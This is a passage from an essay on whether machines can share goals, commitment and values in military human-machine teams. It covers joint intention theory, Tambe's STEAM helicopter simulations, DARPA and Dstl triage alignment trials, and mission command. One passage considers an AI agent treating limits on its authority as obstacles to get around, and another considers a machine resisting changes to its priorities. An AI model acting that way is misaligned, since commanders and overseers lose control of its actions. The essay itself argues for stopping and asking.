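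Another worry is that Bratman's conditions are too demanding even for people. They involve intentions about other people's intentions, and *Intentional joint agency* (2013) points out that young children seem to cooperate long before they have mastered the skills needed to form such intentions. Bratman replies that the complicated contents of these intentions may be only implicit. It may be enough that people are disposed to keep track of each other's part and to react with a sort of "oh darn it!" when they fail to support it. That makes the conditions easier for a machine to meet, since engineers can build and test dispositions. Bratman also claims only that his conditions are sufficient, so a machine that fails to meet one might still share a goal in some other way.

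### A definition that includes a duty to tell

Bratman's conditions only partly settle what a convoy member must do after privately discovering that the goal is finished. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque made this problem the centre of their theory. They asked what makes working jointly worth the trouble. In *Teamwork* (1991), they answered that a member can share the work in a way that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings.

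The theory's term for a joint commitment is a "joint persistent goal". The theory has covered robots as well as people from the start. According to a note in the 1990 paper, readers may take "his" as "her" or "its" (for robots). "Belief" and "goal" are terms in a formal logic, so the definition applies to anything whose states follow the rules of that logic.

The formal definition in the 1990 paper covers two agents. The computer scientist Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), restates the theory for a team of any size. He writes JPG(Θ, p, q), where Θ is the team, p is the completed team action, and q is a condition on which the point of the action depends. The team has this goal if three clauses are true:

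- **p is not yet true, and all members mutually believe this.** Mutual belief means that each believes it, each believes that the others believe it, and so on.
- **All members want p to become true eventually, and they mutually know this.**
- **Each member holds p at least as a "weak goal", and they mutually believe this too.** It continues until they mutually believe that p is achieved, that p is impossible, or that p is irrelevant because q is false.

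Ordinarily, a team member has a weak goal that p if she believes p is not yet true and wants it to be. She also has one if she has privately discovered that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and is committed to making this a mutual belief of the whole team, which in practice usually means telling them.

The definition fails without the weak goal. Suppose the members had to go on wanting p until they mutually believed that it was over. Often one of them would be the first to learn that p was impossible. She couldn't go on pursuing something she believed was impossible, so she would drop it, and the goal would stop being mutual before anyone else knew why. She would have broken the commitment just by learning something. Letting everyone drop the goal as soon as they were unsure of each other would be no better, since that is how the convoy broke up.

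The others, meanwhile, must keep going even if they suspect that somebody else has given up. Levesque and colleagues admit that this may seem odd, because a member can end up working on a goal that her partner already knows is hopeless. They think it is rational because she can rely on her partner to tell her. If everybody stopped at the first doubt, the project would collapse, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side makes the choice that is safest for itself and both end up worse off.

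### The wingman that cannot report

For example, a pilot might fly with two uncrewed wingmen to destroy a mobile missile launcher parked at a crossroads. One wingman, the scout, flies ahead with cameras. The other, the decoy, flies towards the enemy's air defences to draw their fire, while the pilot follows with the weapon. In the definition, p is the destruction of the launcher. The condition q, the reason for destroying it, is that a transport aircraft will pass within the launcher's range at 14:30.

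At 14:05 the enemy jams the radio. At 14:08 the scout reaches the crossroads and finds that the launcher has left and is too far away for the three aircraft to catch.

If the scout merely has a matching aim, its task is now finished. Its program might be "find the launcher; if it is absent, return to base", and the scout could carry that out perfectly without telling the others. The pilot and the decoy would continue towards an empty crossroads, and the decoy might be shot down for nothing.

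A joint persistent goal requires different behaviour. When the scout registers that destroying the launcher is impossible, it stops trying and takes on a new goal, to get the others to believe this too. It may not simply go home or start on another target. It can repeat the message, climb to find a clear line to the pilot, or fly back into her view and make a signal they agreed on beforehand.

The pilot and the decoy can't treat the scout's silence as permission to stop because, for all they know, the launcher is still there and the scout needs them. If the scout reaches the decoy by a short-range laser link, the decoy's goal changes too, and both aircraft must try to inform the pilot.

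The same duty would apply if the scout found the launcher already burning after an artillery strike, since p would then be achieved. It would also apply if the scout learned that the transport flight had been cancelled. The team could still destroy the launcher, but q would be false and the attack would no longer serve a purpose. The scout can recognise this only if somebody has told it why the launcher matters. A wingman whose mission file contains p but not q can report success and failure, but it can't warn its pilot that she is risking her life in a pointless attack.

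#### When no message is certain to arrive

Jamming also exposes a weakness in the theory. Suppose the scout's message gets through and the pilot turns back. The scout doesn't know that the pilot received it, so the pilot sends an acknowledgement, but she doesn't know whether that arrived. Each further message leaves its sender with the same doubt, and the team never reaches mutual belief. Levesque and colleagues avoid this by assuming that members can always eventually reach the right mutual belief. Tambe calls the general problem "notoriously difficult" and leaves it to future work.

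Levesque and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the team can avoid this problem by writing an expiry time into q. The three aircraft might agree before take-off that their commitment to this target lapses at 14:20, whatever has happened. Each has a clock and knows that the others do too, so at 14:20 they can mutually believe that the commitment is over without communicating. An agreement that the attack lapses "if nobody has heard from the scout" wouldn't work, because the scout couldn't tell whether anybody had heard from it. With a fixed time, however, the team will sometimes abandon an attack that would have succeeded five minutes later.

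Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), at the Dutch institute TNO, make a similar recommendation for machines that hunt sea mines. Radio barely works under water, so they want the crew and its underwater vehicles to settle "work agreements" in advance, covering unexpected situations a vehicle may have to handle alone. A mine-hunting crew usually has plenty of time to do this, but a pilot who gets a new target mid-flight may have almost none, and her aircraft would have to rely on standing agreements.

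### The helicopters that flew home alone

Tambe's examples of bad teamwork came from a project in the mid-1990s, when he and his colleagues at the University of Southern California were building software pilots for a simulated battlefield that the US military used for training. Up to eight attack helicopters would fly to a holding point, send one or two scouts ahead, move up to a battle position, fire from behind cover and return to base. The programmers had written special instructions for each point where the pilots had to coordinate, such as when a scout had to report that it had finished.

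This worked with two or three helicopters. With more aircraft and more complicated missions, it produced a series of failures in the exercises of 1995 and 1996. Tambe lists nine of them, which fall into three groups:

| What went wrong | What the new software did about it |
|---|---|
| The commander broke off the fight and flew home alone, leaving the company at the battle position. Another pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling anyone, so the company planned a needless detour round it. | No pilot may end a team task privately. It must first tell the others that the task is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. |
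| One pilot processed its orders early and set off while its teammates stayed at base. Some pilots missed their orders because they were busy. A commander's first message was lost to radio interference, and its company hung indefinitely. | The leader announces the task and every pilot confirms before any of them starts. The leader repeats the message if it gets no answer in time. |
| A scout crashed into a hillside and the company waited for its report for ever. A lone surviving scout waited for a company that no longer existed. Nobody had the job of scouting, so everyone waited. A company that had run out of ammunition didn't realise that its mission was over. | The software states which roles each task depends on. If an essential role is empty, another group takes it over. If none can, the company goes home. |

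The replacement was STEAM, a set of 283 general rules about teamwork. Its central idea is the joint persistent goal. Each software pilot keeps a record of what the team mutually believes, separate from its own private information. When its private information shows that a team task is over but the team record doesn't, the pilot messages the team. In one example, a pilot on the way home sees a tank. It broadcasts that the company must stop following the flight plan, and adds the tank's position so that the others can avoid it.

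Messages have a cost, however, since they take time and can give away a position. STEAM therefore has a pilot speak up only if

τ × Cmt > Cc

where τ is the probability that the others don't already know, Cmt is the cost of the confusion if they don't, and Cc is the cost of sending the message. In good visibility the pilots don't announce that they have passed a waypoint, because everyone can see it and little depends on it. They do announce enemy tanks, because a misunderstanding about tanks could be disastrous even if it is unlikely.

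Suppose that, for the jammed scout, confusion carries a penalty of 100 and sending a message carries a penalty of 5. Under the rule, the scout should transmit whenever there is more than a 5% chance that the pilot doesn't know. Tambe's formula assumes that the message arrives. If only one message in ten gets through, the average benefit of sending one falls to a tenth, and the threshold rises to 50%. The scout should still transmit, because the pilot can't see the crossroads and almost certainly doesn't know.

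#### What the trials showed

Tambe compared three kinds of helicopter team. "Balanced" pilots used the rule, "cautious" ones always communicated, and "reckless" ones hardly ever did. The balanced team of four completed its mission under all six sets of conditions he tried, sending more messages when visibility was poor and fewer when messages carried a higher penalty. The cautious team also succeeded but sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position.

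In another test, with transport helicopters and their escorts, the reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, but it went wrong when Tambe made the transports arrive late at the meeting point. A team that hardly communicates can look efficient as long as everything goes to plan.

All 283 rules used for the attack helicopters also worked unchanged for the transport mission, but only 110 carried over to simulated football, where the players were bad at recognising what their own side was doing. STEAM teams took part in about ten military exercises, and expert human pilots gave them favourable evaluations.

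This is good evidence that a machine can hold a joint goal in the functional sense, but weaker evidence about human-machine teams. The members of each helicopter company were programs built on the same rules, so each could rely on the others to signal when a task was over. A tired human pilot may forget to tell her wingmen that she has changed her mind, and may not know that they will keep flying towards the target until she tells them. For the goal to be joint, she also has to understand her own obligations to the team.

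An air force could test this fairly cheaply during an exercise. It could jam the link, remove the target, and record whether the wingman tries to tell the pilot. It could then run the test again, telling only the pilot that the target is gone, and record whether she tries to tell the wingman.

### Is an installed goal only obeyed?

An obvious objection is that a machine pursues a goal because a designer built it to or a commander instructed it to, so it obeys the goal rather than sharing it. Evans, Robbins and Bryson raise a related doubt about whether people can collaborate at all with products they design.

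STEAM gives the objection some support. In the theory, a joint goal forms only if every member consents. In the working system, a subordinate that initially disagrees with the leader adopts the leader's choice anyway. Tambe designed it this way because negotiation between programs was a research problem of its own. The "confirm" message is therefore closer to "order received" than to "I agree".

Lyons and colleagues accept goals that come from above, since human teams in organisations also get their overall objectives that way. They think it may be inappropriate to expect a human-machine team to evaluate goals broadly, and that it should consider its immediate goals within the larger ones the service has set. It is sensible to limit a wingman's decisions in this way, but the wingman should still know what the larger goals are. The scout needed to know about the transport flight to recognise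 that the attack had become pointless. Armies that practise mission command explain the purpose of an order to their soldiers partly for this reason.

#### The conscript

The objection also seems to prove too much. A conscript doesn't choose the war, his unit or the hill he has to take. If people couldn't share a goal that others set for them, conscript armies would never have contained any teams. A conscript who hates the war may still want to get his section across a road alive. He covers the others while they run, and shouts if he sees a sniper. If he slipped away without telling them, they would have the same complaint as the farmer at the bridge, with stronger grounds. So the origin of a goal doesn't decide whether people share it.

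Team members also don't all need the same reason for pursuing a shared goal. Bratman's travellers could have different reasons for going to Boston, and a conscript may cover his section out of friendship, fear of punishment or a wish to get home, so it would be odd to demand a purer motive from a drone.

But not every conscript shares the goal. Shapiro criticises philosophers for studying mostly small groups of equals who are all committed to what they are doing, such as two people painting a house. He mentions "fighting a war under conscription" as something people do together although many are not committed to its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an American graduate student whose rocket research helps the United States to win the space race. The student likes the funding but doesn't care about the race, so he contributes to his country's goal without sharing it.

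The conscript can support the case for the machine in two ways. If he cares about getting his section across the road, he shows that an imposed goal can become a shared one. A conscript who only does as he is told, without caring about the goal, shows that people can take part in a large joint effort without sharing its goal, and a drone could certainly take part in a war that way. But this wouldn't make the drone a member of a team in Salas's sense, which requires members to value the goal. A section with several such conscripts would probably not feel like much of a team either.

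The comparison fails because the conscript can do more with the goal after he receives it. For one thing, he can understand it. If his orders are to protect a village, he can see that shelling it would defeat the purpose, even if nobody listed shelling among the forbidden methods. This difference is one of degree, and it has shrunk. An AI agent built on a language model can often explain the purpose of an order and notice when a plan works against it. The helicopter pilots of 1997 could do so only where a programmer had written down the condition.

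The conscript can also refuse, by deserting or by declaring himself a conscientious objector and going to prison. Most conscripts do neither, but because they could, their commanders have to persuade or threaten them. Engineers could build a wingman that declines certain targets, and this might save lives, but in refusing it would still be following an instruction from the people who wrote its other instructions. The conscript didn't choose the parents and teachers who shaped his conscience either, but he can turn against what they taught him, and they can't rewrite his conscience overnight if it proves inconvenient.

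Finally, a soldier can endorse the aim. A conscript may come to believe that the village is worth defending, and may go on believing it after his commanders lose interest. He might argue against the order to withdraw, or regret it for the rest of his life. If a commander deletes the village from a machine wingman's mission file, the wingman flies somewhere else, with no remaining wish to defend the village.

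## Whether a machine can be committed or share values

The wingman might have defended the village through jamming, damage and bad weather until the commander deleted it from the mission file. An engineer could reasonably call that commitment, meaning persistence. A soldier, meaning an obligation to others, might object that the wingman had promised nothing to anyone and let nobody down by leaving.

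Commitment can mean persistence or obligation. Someone who has decided to run every morning shows persistence if she still goes out when it rains, because she doesn't drop a plan without good reason. She owes nobody an explanation if she later changes her mind. But if she has agreed to run with a neighbour, she has an obligation to him and can't simply stay in bed.

Machines can be persistent. A joint persistent goal is a formal specification of persistence, and Tambe's software helicopters followed it well. Getting a machine to give up at the right moment is often harder. For example, a machine wingman that keeps searching for its target until it runs out of fuel is too persistent to be useful. Whether a machine can be under an obligation is a much more difficult question.

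### Gilbert's joint commitment

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that obligation is central to acting together. Her best-known example is two people on a walk. If they merely happen to be side by side, either can speed up and leave without wronging the other. But if they are walking together and one draws ahead without a word, the other has a right to demand an explanation, which a passer-by does not.

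Gilbert explains this by saying that the two walkers have made a joint commitment. People make one when they each openly show that they are ready to be committed with the others, and all of them know this. They don't need a formal promise, since "Shall we?" and a nod are enough. Unlike a personal decision, which a person can cancel alone, a joint commitment belongs to everyone who made it, so no member can cancel it without the others' agreement. Each member owes it to the others to do his part, and they have the standing to demand that he do it and to rebuke him if he doesn't.

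Gilbert thinks these obligations are not moral ones. Two burglars who agree to rob a house owe it to each other to turn up, although neither ought to go. She also thinks people can bind themselves this way under pressure, so a conscript who never wanted to be in the army can still make a joint commitment with his section. If he nods when another soldier says "cover me while I cross", that soldier can hold him to it.

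Gilbert gives the other members a say in whether a member may stop. This is stricter than a joint persistent goal, under which a member who finds that the goal is over only has to tell the others.

An engineer could program an uncrewed wingman to confirm each task and never leave until the pilot releases it. It would then meet part of Gilbert's definition in the functional sense, and more dependably than most people do. But the definition also applies to the pilot, and she can send the wingman away, replace it or sacrifice it as a decoy without its agreement. She may have to explain the loss to her squadron commander, but she owes the aircraft no explanation. Because only the wingman needs permission to leave, the arrangement looks more like a control setting than a joint commitment.

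Military teams are unequal too, and a lieutenant can send a private away without asking him. But if the lieutenant abandons the private on a hillside, the private has a serious complaint, and the army may well punish the lieutenant.

### Rebuking an aircraft

Suppose a wingman leaves its pilot in the middle of an attack because its software has misread a fuel sensor. She barely gets home and is furious. She could shout at the aircraft, and if it has a language model on board, it could explain what happened and apologise.

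If a human wingman had left her, she would be rebuking him for failing her and demanding an explanation. He might answer that she had given him the wrong radio frequency, and he might be right. If he accepted the rebuke, he would be admitting that he had owed her something, and he would probably lose some pride and perhaps his place in the squadron. The aircraft's apology is much weaker evidence of such an admission, because engineers could add the same apology to every aircraft in the fleet with a software update.

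The nearest substitutes for a rebuke are retraining, in which engineers correct the software, and withdrawal, in which the air force grounds the aircraft. Either one protects the next pilot. Retraining may work better than a rebuke, because a correction can reach every copy of the software, while a rebuke reaches one person. If the only point of a rebuke is to improve behaviour, these substitutes should be enough.

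Armed forces also retrain and ground people, but they distinguish this from blaming them. A pilot who misread a gauge because he was poorly taught goes back to the simulator. If he abandoned the mission for his own convenience, he faces a disciplinary hearing, even if he could have flown it perfectly. The aircraft can be retrained or grounded, but it can't be disciplined.

A teammate's rebuke also comes from the person the failure harmed. The pilot can file a report about her wingman, but the programme office and the manufacturer decide whether to change the aircraft. She can still blame people, such as a manager who released the software without testing it. In the normative sense, then, her commitments are with those people rather than with the aircraft they made.

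Some philosophers would say that accepting a rebuke depends only on what one does afterwards, and would expect machines to be capable of it eventually. They could be right, but a pilot would still want to know that the machine's next update would not undo what it had accepted.

### The basic compact

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), who study how people coordinate at work, require less for joint activity than Gilbert does. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, they say that any joint activity rests on a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to keep coordination working. The participants put some of their own short-term goals aside, correct misunderstandings when they notice them, and tell the others before they drop out. They have to keep renewing the compact, for example by taking turns and showing interest in a conversation.

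The participants in a compact don't even need a shared goal. Drivers on a motorway each want only to get home safely, but they are still in a compact about the rules of the road. A driver rushing someone to hospital may have good reason to break those rules, and she can switch on her hazard lights to warn the others that she is no longer predictable. The compact requires her to signal, but she doesn't need the other drivers' permission, as she would under a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense.

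A machine could keep much of this agreement. Of the ten challenges that Klein and colleagues set for designers, these bear most directly on commitment:

- **Entering the compact (challenge 1).** The machine has to understand and accept the joint goals and its own role, and signal if it is unable or unwilling to take a full part.
- **Revealing status and intentions (challenge 5).** Its teammates have to be able to see what it is doing and what it will do next. Airline pilots have often found themselves baffled by their own flight computers.
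- **Negotiating goals (challenge 7).** When the situation changes, it has to be able to discuss and revise its goals with the others.
- **Controlling costs (challenge 10).** Coordination takes time and energy. Each member has to be willing to spend some, and must try not to waste the others'.

Managing attention (challenge 9) is also partly about commitment. Klein and colleagues describe an autopilot that compensates for ice on one wing without showing the crew that anything is wrong. When it can no longer compensate, the crew suddenly have to take over an aircraft that is hard to control. The autopilot was persistent, but a committed colleague would have warned the crew earlier. The remaining challenges are mainly about coordination: modelling the other members, being predictable, taking direction, reading signals and planning collaboratively.

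Taking direction (challenge 4) is hard to reconcile with commitment. Klein and colleagues recommend "policies", rules that let people change the limits on a machine's behaviour without rewriting its code or needing its cooperation. Air forces are right to want machines that can be controlled this way. But challenge 1 requires the machine to *accept* its role, and its acceptance can't matter very much if the designers have made it unnecessary.

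In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make. They hoped that machines might one day join in as a young child or a novice does, taking words too literally and missing nuance. That comparison now fits only in part. An AI agent of late 2026 can follow nuance in a conversation and say that it can't finish a job. But its words don't always reliably predict its actions, and a compact depends more on that reliability than on fluent language.

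### Behaving, representing and caring

Ladetto asked about values, and a machine can have a value in at least three easily confused ways. An example of a value is the principle that the most badly wounded patient has priority, whoever he is.

A program that sorts patients by the severity of their injuries behaves in line with this principle, but it may contain nothing about fairness. If someone gives it a list sorted by rank without severity scores, it may leave the highest-ranking patients at the top.

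Another system might represent the principle, meaning that it holds a description of the value and uses it to choose. Language models can do this. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu and colleagues (2024) wrote triage scenarios in which each possible answer shows a high or low level of some attribute, such as aversion to risk. The model must pick the answer that matches the level the researchers have set. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a system that sets these levels through the prompt, and lists the dataset's attributes, which include fairness, utilitarianism and "moral desert", meaning how far a patient deserves help. In one scenario, the model with no special setting treats a thief first because the thief's injuries are more serious. Another setting could lead it to treat somebody else first.

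The software firm Kitware built a version for the US military that separates the value from the choice even more clearly. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a system in which a language model scores each option against the attributes, and a statistical formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The system takes a medic's values as a target, which engineers can replace with another medic's.

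Caring about the principle is different again. A medic who cares about it notices when someone has skipped a wounded prisoner, even if checking on prisoners isn't her job. She gives up sleep to follow it, and she may feel bad for years about a man she left waiting too long. If her colonel tells her to treat officers first, she will at least argue.

Training gives a language model default tendencies, so it may do more than represent values. The model that treated the thief first had not been told to do so. If such a tendency persisted under pressure and affected which details the model responded to, it would serve some of the same functions as caring does in a medic. But a machine that cared more would probably be harder for an army to command, because it would resist changes to its priorities. Klein and colleagues' fourth challenge is for designers to avoid such resistance.

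### The triage trials

DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whether people are more willing to delegate difficult decisions to an AI that has priorities like their own and decides as they would. As part of a joint British and American project, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with DARPA's methods in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. The participants included airborne medics of 16 Medical Regiment, according to ParaData, an archive of British airborne forces.

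Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the design. Each medic first worked through mass-casualty scenarios on a computer and then in virtual reality, so that the researchers could measure his or her priorities. None of the scenarios had a correct answer. They covered four priorities:

- merit: whether to treat an injured attacker or the victim first
- affiliation: whether to favour someone from a similar military background when the injuries are comparable
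- the quality of life a patient could expect
- the quantity of life

An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or differed from them. The participant reviewed the medic's decisions and said whether he or she would trust the medic enough to delegate. The researchers did not reveal that the medic was an AI until after the exercise.

Dstl's March 2026 account gives no results. According to UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*, the analysis was still under way. But the programme's American studies have produced figures, and their methods are similar enough for the figures to be useful.

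#### How to measure a match

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, explain the measurement. A participant answers a series of short dilemmas. In one, there are two casualties and five possible courses of action, and the choice shows how strongly the participant prefers to save the largest number of people. The researchers turn the answers into a probability distribution, because people aren't perfectly consistent and an average would hide that. They do the same for the AI and then compare the two distributions with a standard measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

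JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

P is the medic's distribution, Q is the AI's, M is the average of the two, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

As a simplified example, suppose a medic chooses to save the greater number in 80% of dilemmas and the worst-wounded patient in the other 20%. An AI with the same split scores 0, one that always saves the greater number scores about 0.11, and one with the opposite split scores about 0.28.

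In this simplified case, a loaded die that came up "greater number" 80% of the time would also score a perfect 0. The die's exceptions would be random, whereas the medic presumably had reasons for hers, perhaps that those patients were children or were certain to die without immediate help. A good score therefore shows only that two patterns of choice are alike, which is the weakest of the three ways of sharing a value.

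#### What the American studies found

The early results were mixed. Cohn and colleagues first showed the AI's decisions to 32 military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics, who didn't know whether a person or a machine had made them. A closer match did not significantly predict trust. The researchers then shortened the scenarios, added a score for the severity of each injury, and showed participants the options the AI had rejected. This time a match on the priority of saving the most lives predicted trust and delegation, but a match on quality of life did not. When the researchers re-scored the same answers with a new method, a match on either priority predicted both trust and delegation.

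The last step deserves some caution. Researchers who change their scoring method after a disappointing result may well have improved it, but they need to test it on new participants to show that. Another reason for caution is that Cohn and most of his colleagues work for a contractor on the programme.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports later results from the programme's evaluation team. In the study, 64 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics, each rated AI decision-makers that matched them to different degrees. They tended to trust closer matches more, but the correlation was only about 0.2. That accounts for roughly 5% of the differences in trust, so their trust depended mostly on other factors.

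When participants had to choose between an AI tuned to their own priorities and an untuned one, they chose the tuned one 85% of the time. This doesn't show that they wanted to delegate at all, since a medic who had to pick one of two delegates may have preferred to decide for herself. According to Kitware, DARPA wants to raise the share of decisions that people hand over from 60% in the first phase to 85% in the second, on cybersecurity.

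Untrained people seem to react similarly. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) asked 263 civilians to judge an AI's triage decisions. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI had made the same choice as the participant. Explanations raised trust most when the participant and the AI already agreed, so they seem to reinforce trust more than they create it.

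#### What a match can show about shared values

These studies are reasonable evidence that people prefer a delegate whose priorities resemble their own. Hiding the AI was a good way to test this, since it stopped participants from reacting to the idea of a machine, but it limits what the British trials can show about teams. A medic who believed she was judging another medic may have assumed that he cared about his patients. If she trusted him partly for that reason, she might stop trusting him on learning that he was an AI. Having participants judge the same decisions again after the reveal would help to settle this.

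A match between an AI's values and its user's also doesn't make those values good. A medic who favours his own unit will presumably prefer an AI that does the same. The First Geneva Convention allows medics to put one patient before another only for urgent medical reasons, so an AI that copied a preference for treating victims before badly injured attackers could help its user break the law. Dstl tested affiliation only where the injuries were comparable, which is less troubling. Still, an AI tuned to agree with the medic is less likely than a good human colleague with different priorities to point out that a prisoner is worse off than the medic's own corporal.

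*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a person deciding whether to delegate should consider the accuracy of the delegate's beliefs and its abilities as well as its values. In triage, a stranger with slightly different priorities who can recognise internal bleeding may be a much better choice than a like-minded one who can't. The paper also finds that trusting a delegate with every kind of problem requires near-perfect alignment of values. Triage is a fairly narrow task, but a military team faces many others.

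### Acting on the commander's intent

Mission command gives armies a test of whether a subordinate shares their purposes. A commander states what she wants to achieve and why, and lets her subordinates choose the means within set limits. The Prussian army developed the idea in the nineteenth century, when its forces had become too large and fast for a general to direct in detail. Subordinates must be committed to the purpose of an order, which sometimes means departing from its wording.

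Suppose a captain sends an uncrewed vehicle to deliver ammunition to a platoon at a farm. It must arrive by 06:00 so that the platoon can hold the road. At 05:30 the platoon falls back to a wood, and jamming cuts the vehicle's link to headquarters.

A vehicle that only follows the order will deliver the ammunition to an empty farm, or to the enemy. If its instructions also include the purpose, and it can detect where the platoon has gone, it could work out that it should drive to the wood. AI agents of late 2026 can often reason this way, although it is easier in a headquarters than in a muddy vehicle with damaged sensors.

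Suppose the vehicle passes three badly wounded soldiers from another company. It could unload the ammunition and carry them to an aid post, but the platoon might then lose the road. The captain's order doesn't cover this. A sergeant who had served with her for a year would probably know what she would want, and he would care about the three soldiers whatever she wanted. The vehicle would need some representation of her wider priorities. Cohn and colleagues suggest that their value profiles could extend to command systems and rules of engagement, so an engineer might try to supply one this way. But a dozen answers about triage are a limited guide to how a captain would weigh holding a road against saving three soldiers.

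#### How a commander checks

Commanders check that human subordinates understand a mission before it starts. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the US Army's research laboratory, describe two routines for this. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they will carry it out, including the risks and what else they need. Madison and colleagues think subordinates also show their commitment to the mission this way.

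A language model would probably do well at both briefs, because it can clearly restate almost any order. The briefs therefore prove less about a model than about a lieutenant, who has usually thought about the intent if he can restate it clearly, and who knows that his captain will remember what he said. A more informative test would be to change the situation without warning halfway through an exercise and see whether the machine still serves the purpose.

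#### What Australian officers expect

The best study of mission command and machines is *From Tools to Teammates* by Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), who interviewed 17 serving Australian Army officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian expert. The study is good evidence of what officers believe, but it did not test any machines, and it appeared before agents built on language models were in use.

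Neads and colleagues expect machines to become team members in a functional sense but are more doubtful about the social side of mission command. Australian soldiers describe loyalty partly as "mateship", an obligation to one another, and officers value rehearsals and war games for the sense of common purpose and obligation they create. A machine can take part in a rehearsal, and its software may perform better afterwards. But Neads and colleagues say machines cannot reciprocate emotions, so soldiers judge them mainly by how reliable, predictable and useful they are.

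They also report that the digital systems of the time tended to fail suddenly at the edge of the conditions they were built for, often without warning the operator. A lieutenant who can't handle a situation, by contrast, usually slows down or asks for help. Sudden failure is a particular problem for mission command, because commanders give subordinates freedom so that they can handle situations nobody foresaw, and nobody has tested the machine in those situations. Today's general-purpose models cover a much wider range of conditions than the systems of 2021, but their limits may be harder to find in advance.

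Another difficulty, as Neads and colleagues point out, is that officers want autonomous systems to surprise the enemy yet be predictable to their own side. Human teams partly solve this through long acquaintance. A captain may not know what her sergeant will do, but she knows what he will be trying to achieve. Counting a machine's correct outputs doesn't measure that kind of understanding. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the US Army War College, similarly argues that a model's reliability in isolation is the wrong test once an AI system recommends actions under uncertainty.

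It would be unfair, though, to hold machines to a standard that armies rarely apply to people. One of the Australian officers said that mission command and micromanagement tend to occur together. Generals can use video feeds and digital maps to watch a platoon and interfere, and many do. Another officer said that commanders are uncomfortable when the decision-making process isn't theirs, and "even less comfortable if decisions are vested in machines". Commanders might therefore never let a machine act on their intent, even if it could do so quite well.

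### Persistence within a mandate

Commanders also have a better reason for caution. A subordinate who understands the purpose and cares only about achieving it may ignore the limits on the means. Mission command needs both persistence and restraint, and greater persistence doesn't bring greater restraint. If the shortest route to the wood runs through a minefield that the captain has forbidden, or through a village she has promised not to enter, the supply vehicle has to stay out of both, even if it arrives late.

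An agent that is very good at getting around obstacles may treat a limit on its authority as another obstacle. Soldiers do this too, and armies sometimes praise it as initiative and sometimes punish it as a crime. A commander would want a soldier or a machine to tell her in good time that the job can't be done within the limits, and to ask whether she wants to change the job or the limits. An army could test a machine for this by giving it tasks that it can complete only by exceeding its authority, and counting how often it stops and asks.

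## Whether solidarity can include a machine

Solidarity is a readiness to make sacrifices or take risks for other members of a group because they are members. A soldier who keeps to his orders under pressure shows commitment to the mission. If he also crosses an open field to fetch a wounded man from his section, he does it for the man. A lifeguard who swims out to any drowning stranger is brave, but she isn't showing solidarity with him. A private shows solidarity when he gives his last dry socks to another man in his section, even if the two can't stand each other.

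Ladetto thought solidarity was part of what drives a team's members. Solidarity fits a machine less easily than persistence or a shared goal, because it is unclear what would count as a sacrifice for an uncrewed wingman.

### Friendship and commitment to the job

Military researchers mostly write about "cohesion", meaning whatever holds a unit together. In a 1993 report for the research organisation RAND, the psychologist Robert MacCoun divided it into social cohesion, which is friendship and emotional closeness among members, and task cohesion, which is their commitment to a job that needs all of them. A platoon of close friends who agree to skip training has high social cohesion but little task cohesion. A surgical team whose members avoid one another socially may still have high task cohesion.

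Solidarity is close to social cohesion, but liking people and being willing to suffer for them can each occur without the other. *Why They Fight* (Wong, Kolditz and colleagues, 2003) quotes an American soldier in Iraq whose unit had bickered through almost six months of living together. He said that when artillery began to land, they all looked out for each other as though the quarrels had never happened.

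The dispute over what matters in combat goes back to a 1948 study of German prisoners of the Second World War. The sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz wanted to know why some Wehrmacht soldiers had fought on when Germany had plainly lost. They found much of the answer in the soldier's "primary group", the men of his own company, and concluded that loyalty to Hitler was a secondary motive. A soldier worried less about himself as long as the group met his basic needs, respected him and gave him some sense of power. He surrendered more readily if the group broke up.

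Samuel Stouffer's surveys of American soldiers in the same war similarly found that they named loyalty to their comrades as a source of support in combat more often than anything except prayer. But Charles Moskos, who interviewed soldiers in Vietnam, thought such bonds might come from self-interest, since a man who looks after his neighbour can expect the same in return.

Some historians objected that this theory left out what German soldiers believed. *Psychology of “comradeship” in Hitler’s armies* (2023) recounts Thomas Kühne's complaint that the theory cleanses the typical soldier of any Nazi identity by making him appear to have fought only for his friends. Omer Bartov attributed the soldiers' solidarity partly to a racist picture of the enemy. According to the historian Fritz, an earlier writer accepted that ideology mattered before combat but thought loyalty to the group took over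 once the fighting started. Bartov argued that ideology was decisive even during combat.

In the United States, the argument resumed in the 1990s over gay soldiers. The Pentagon's policy on homosexual conduct assumed that their presence would damage unit cohesion, so it mattered whether cohesion affected how well units fight. MacCoun concluded that performance goes with task cohesion and has little to do with social cohesion, which can even do harm. For example, close-knit groups without the right norms may have made "fragging" easier in Vietnam, where soldiers attacked their own superiors in nearly 800 cases. The political scientist Elizabeth Kier found no persuasive evidence in fifty years of research that bonds within the primary group make militaries more effective.

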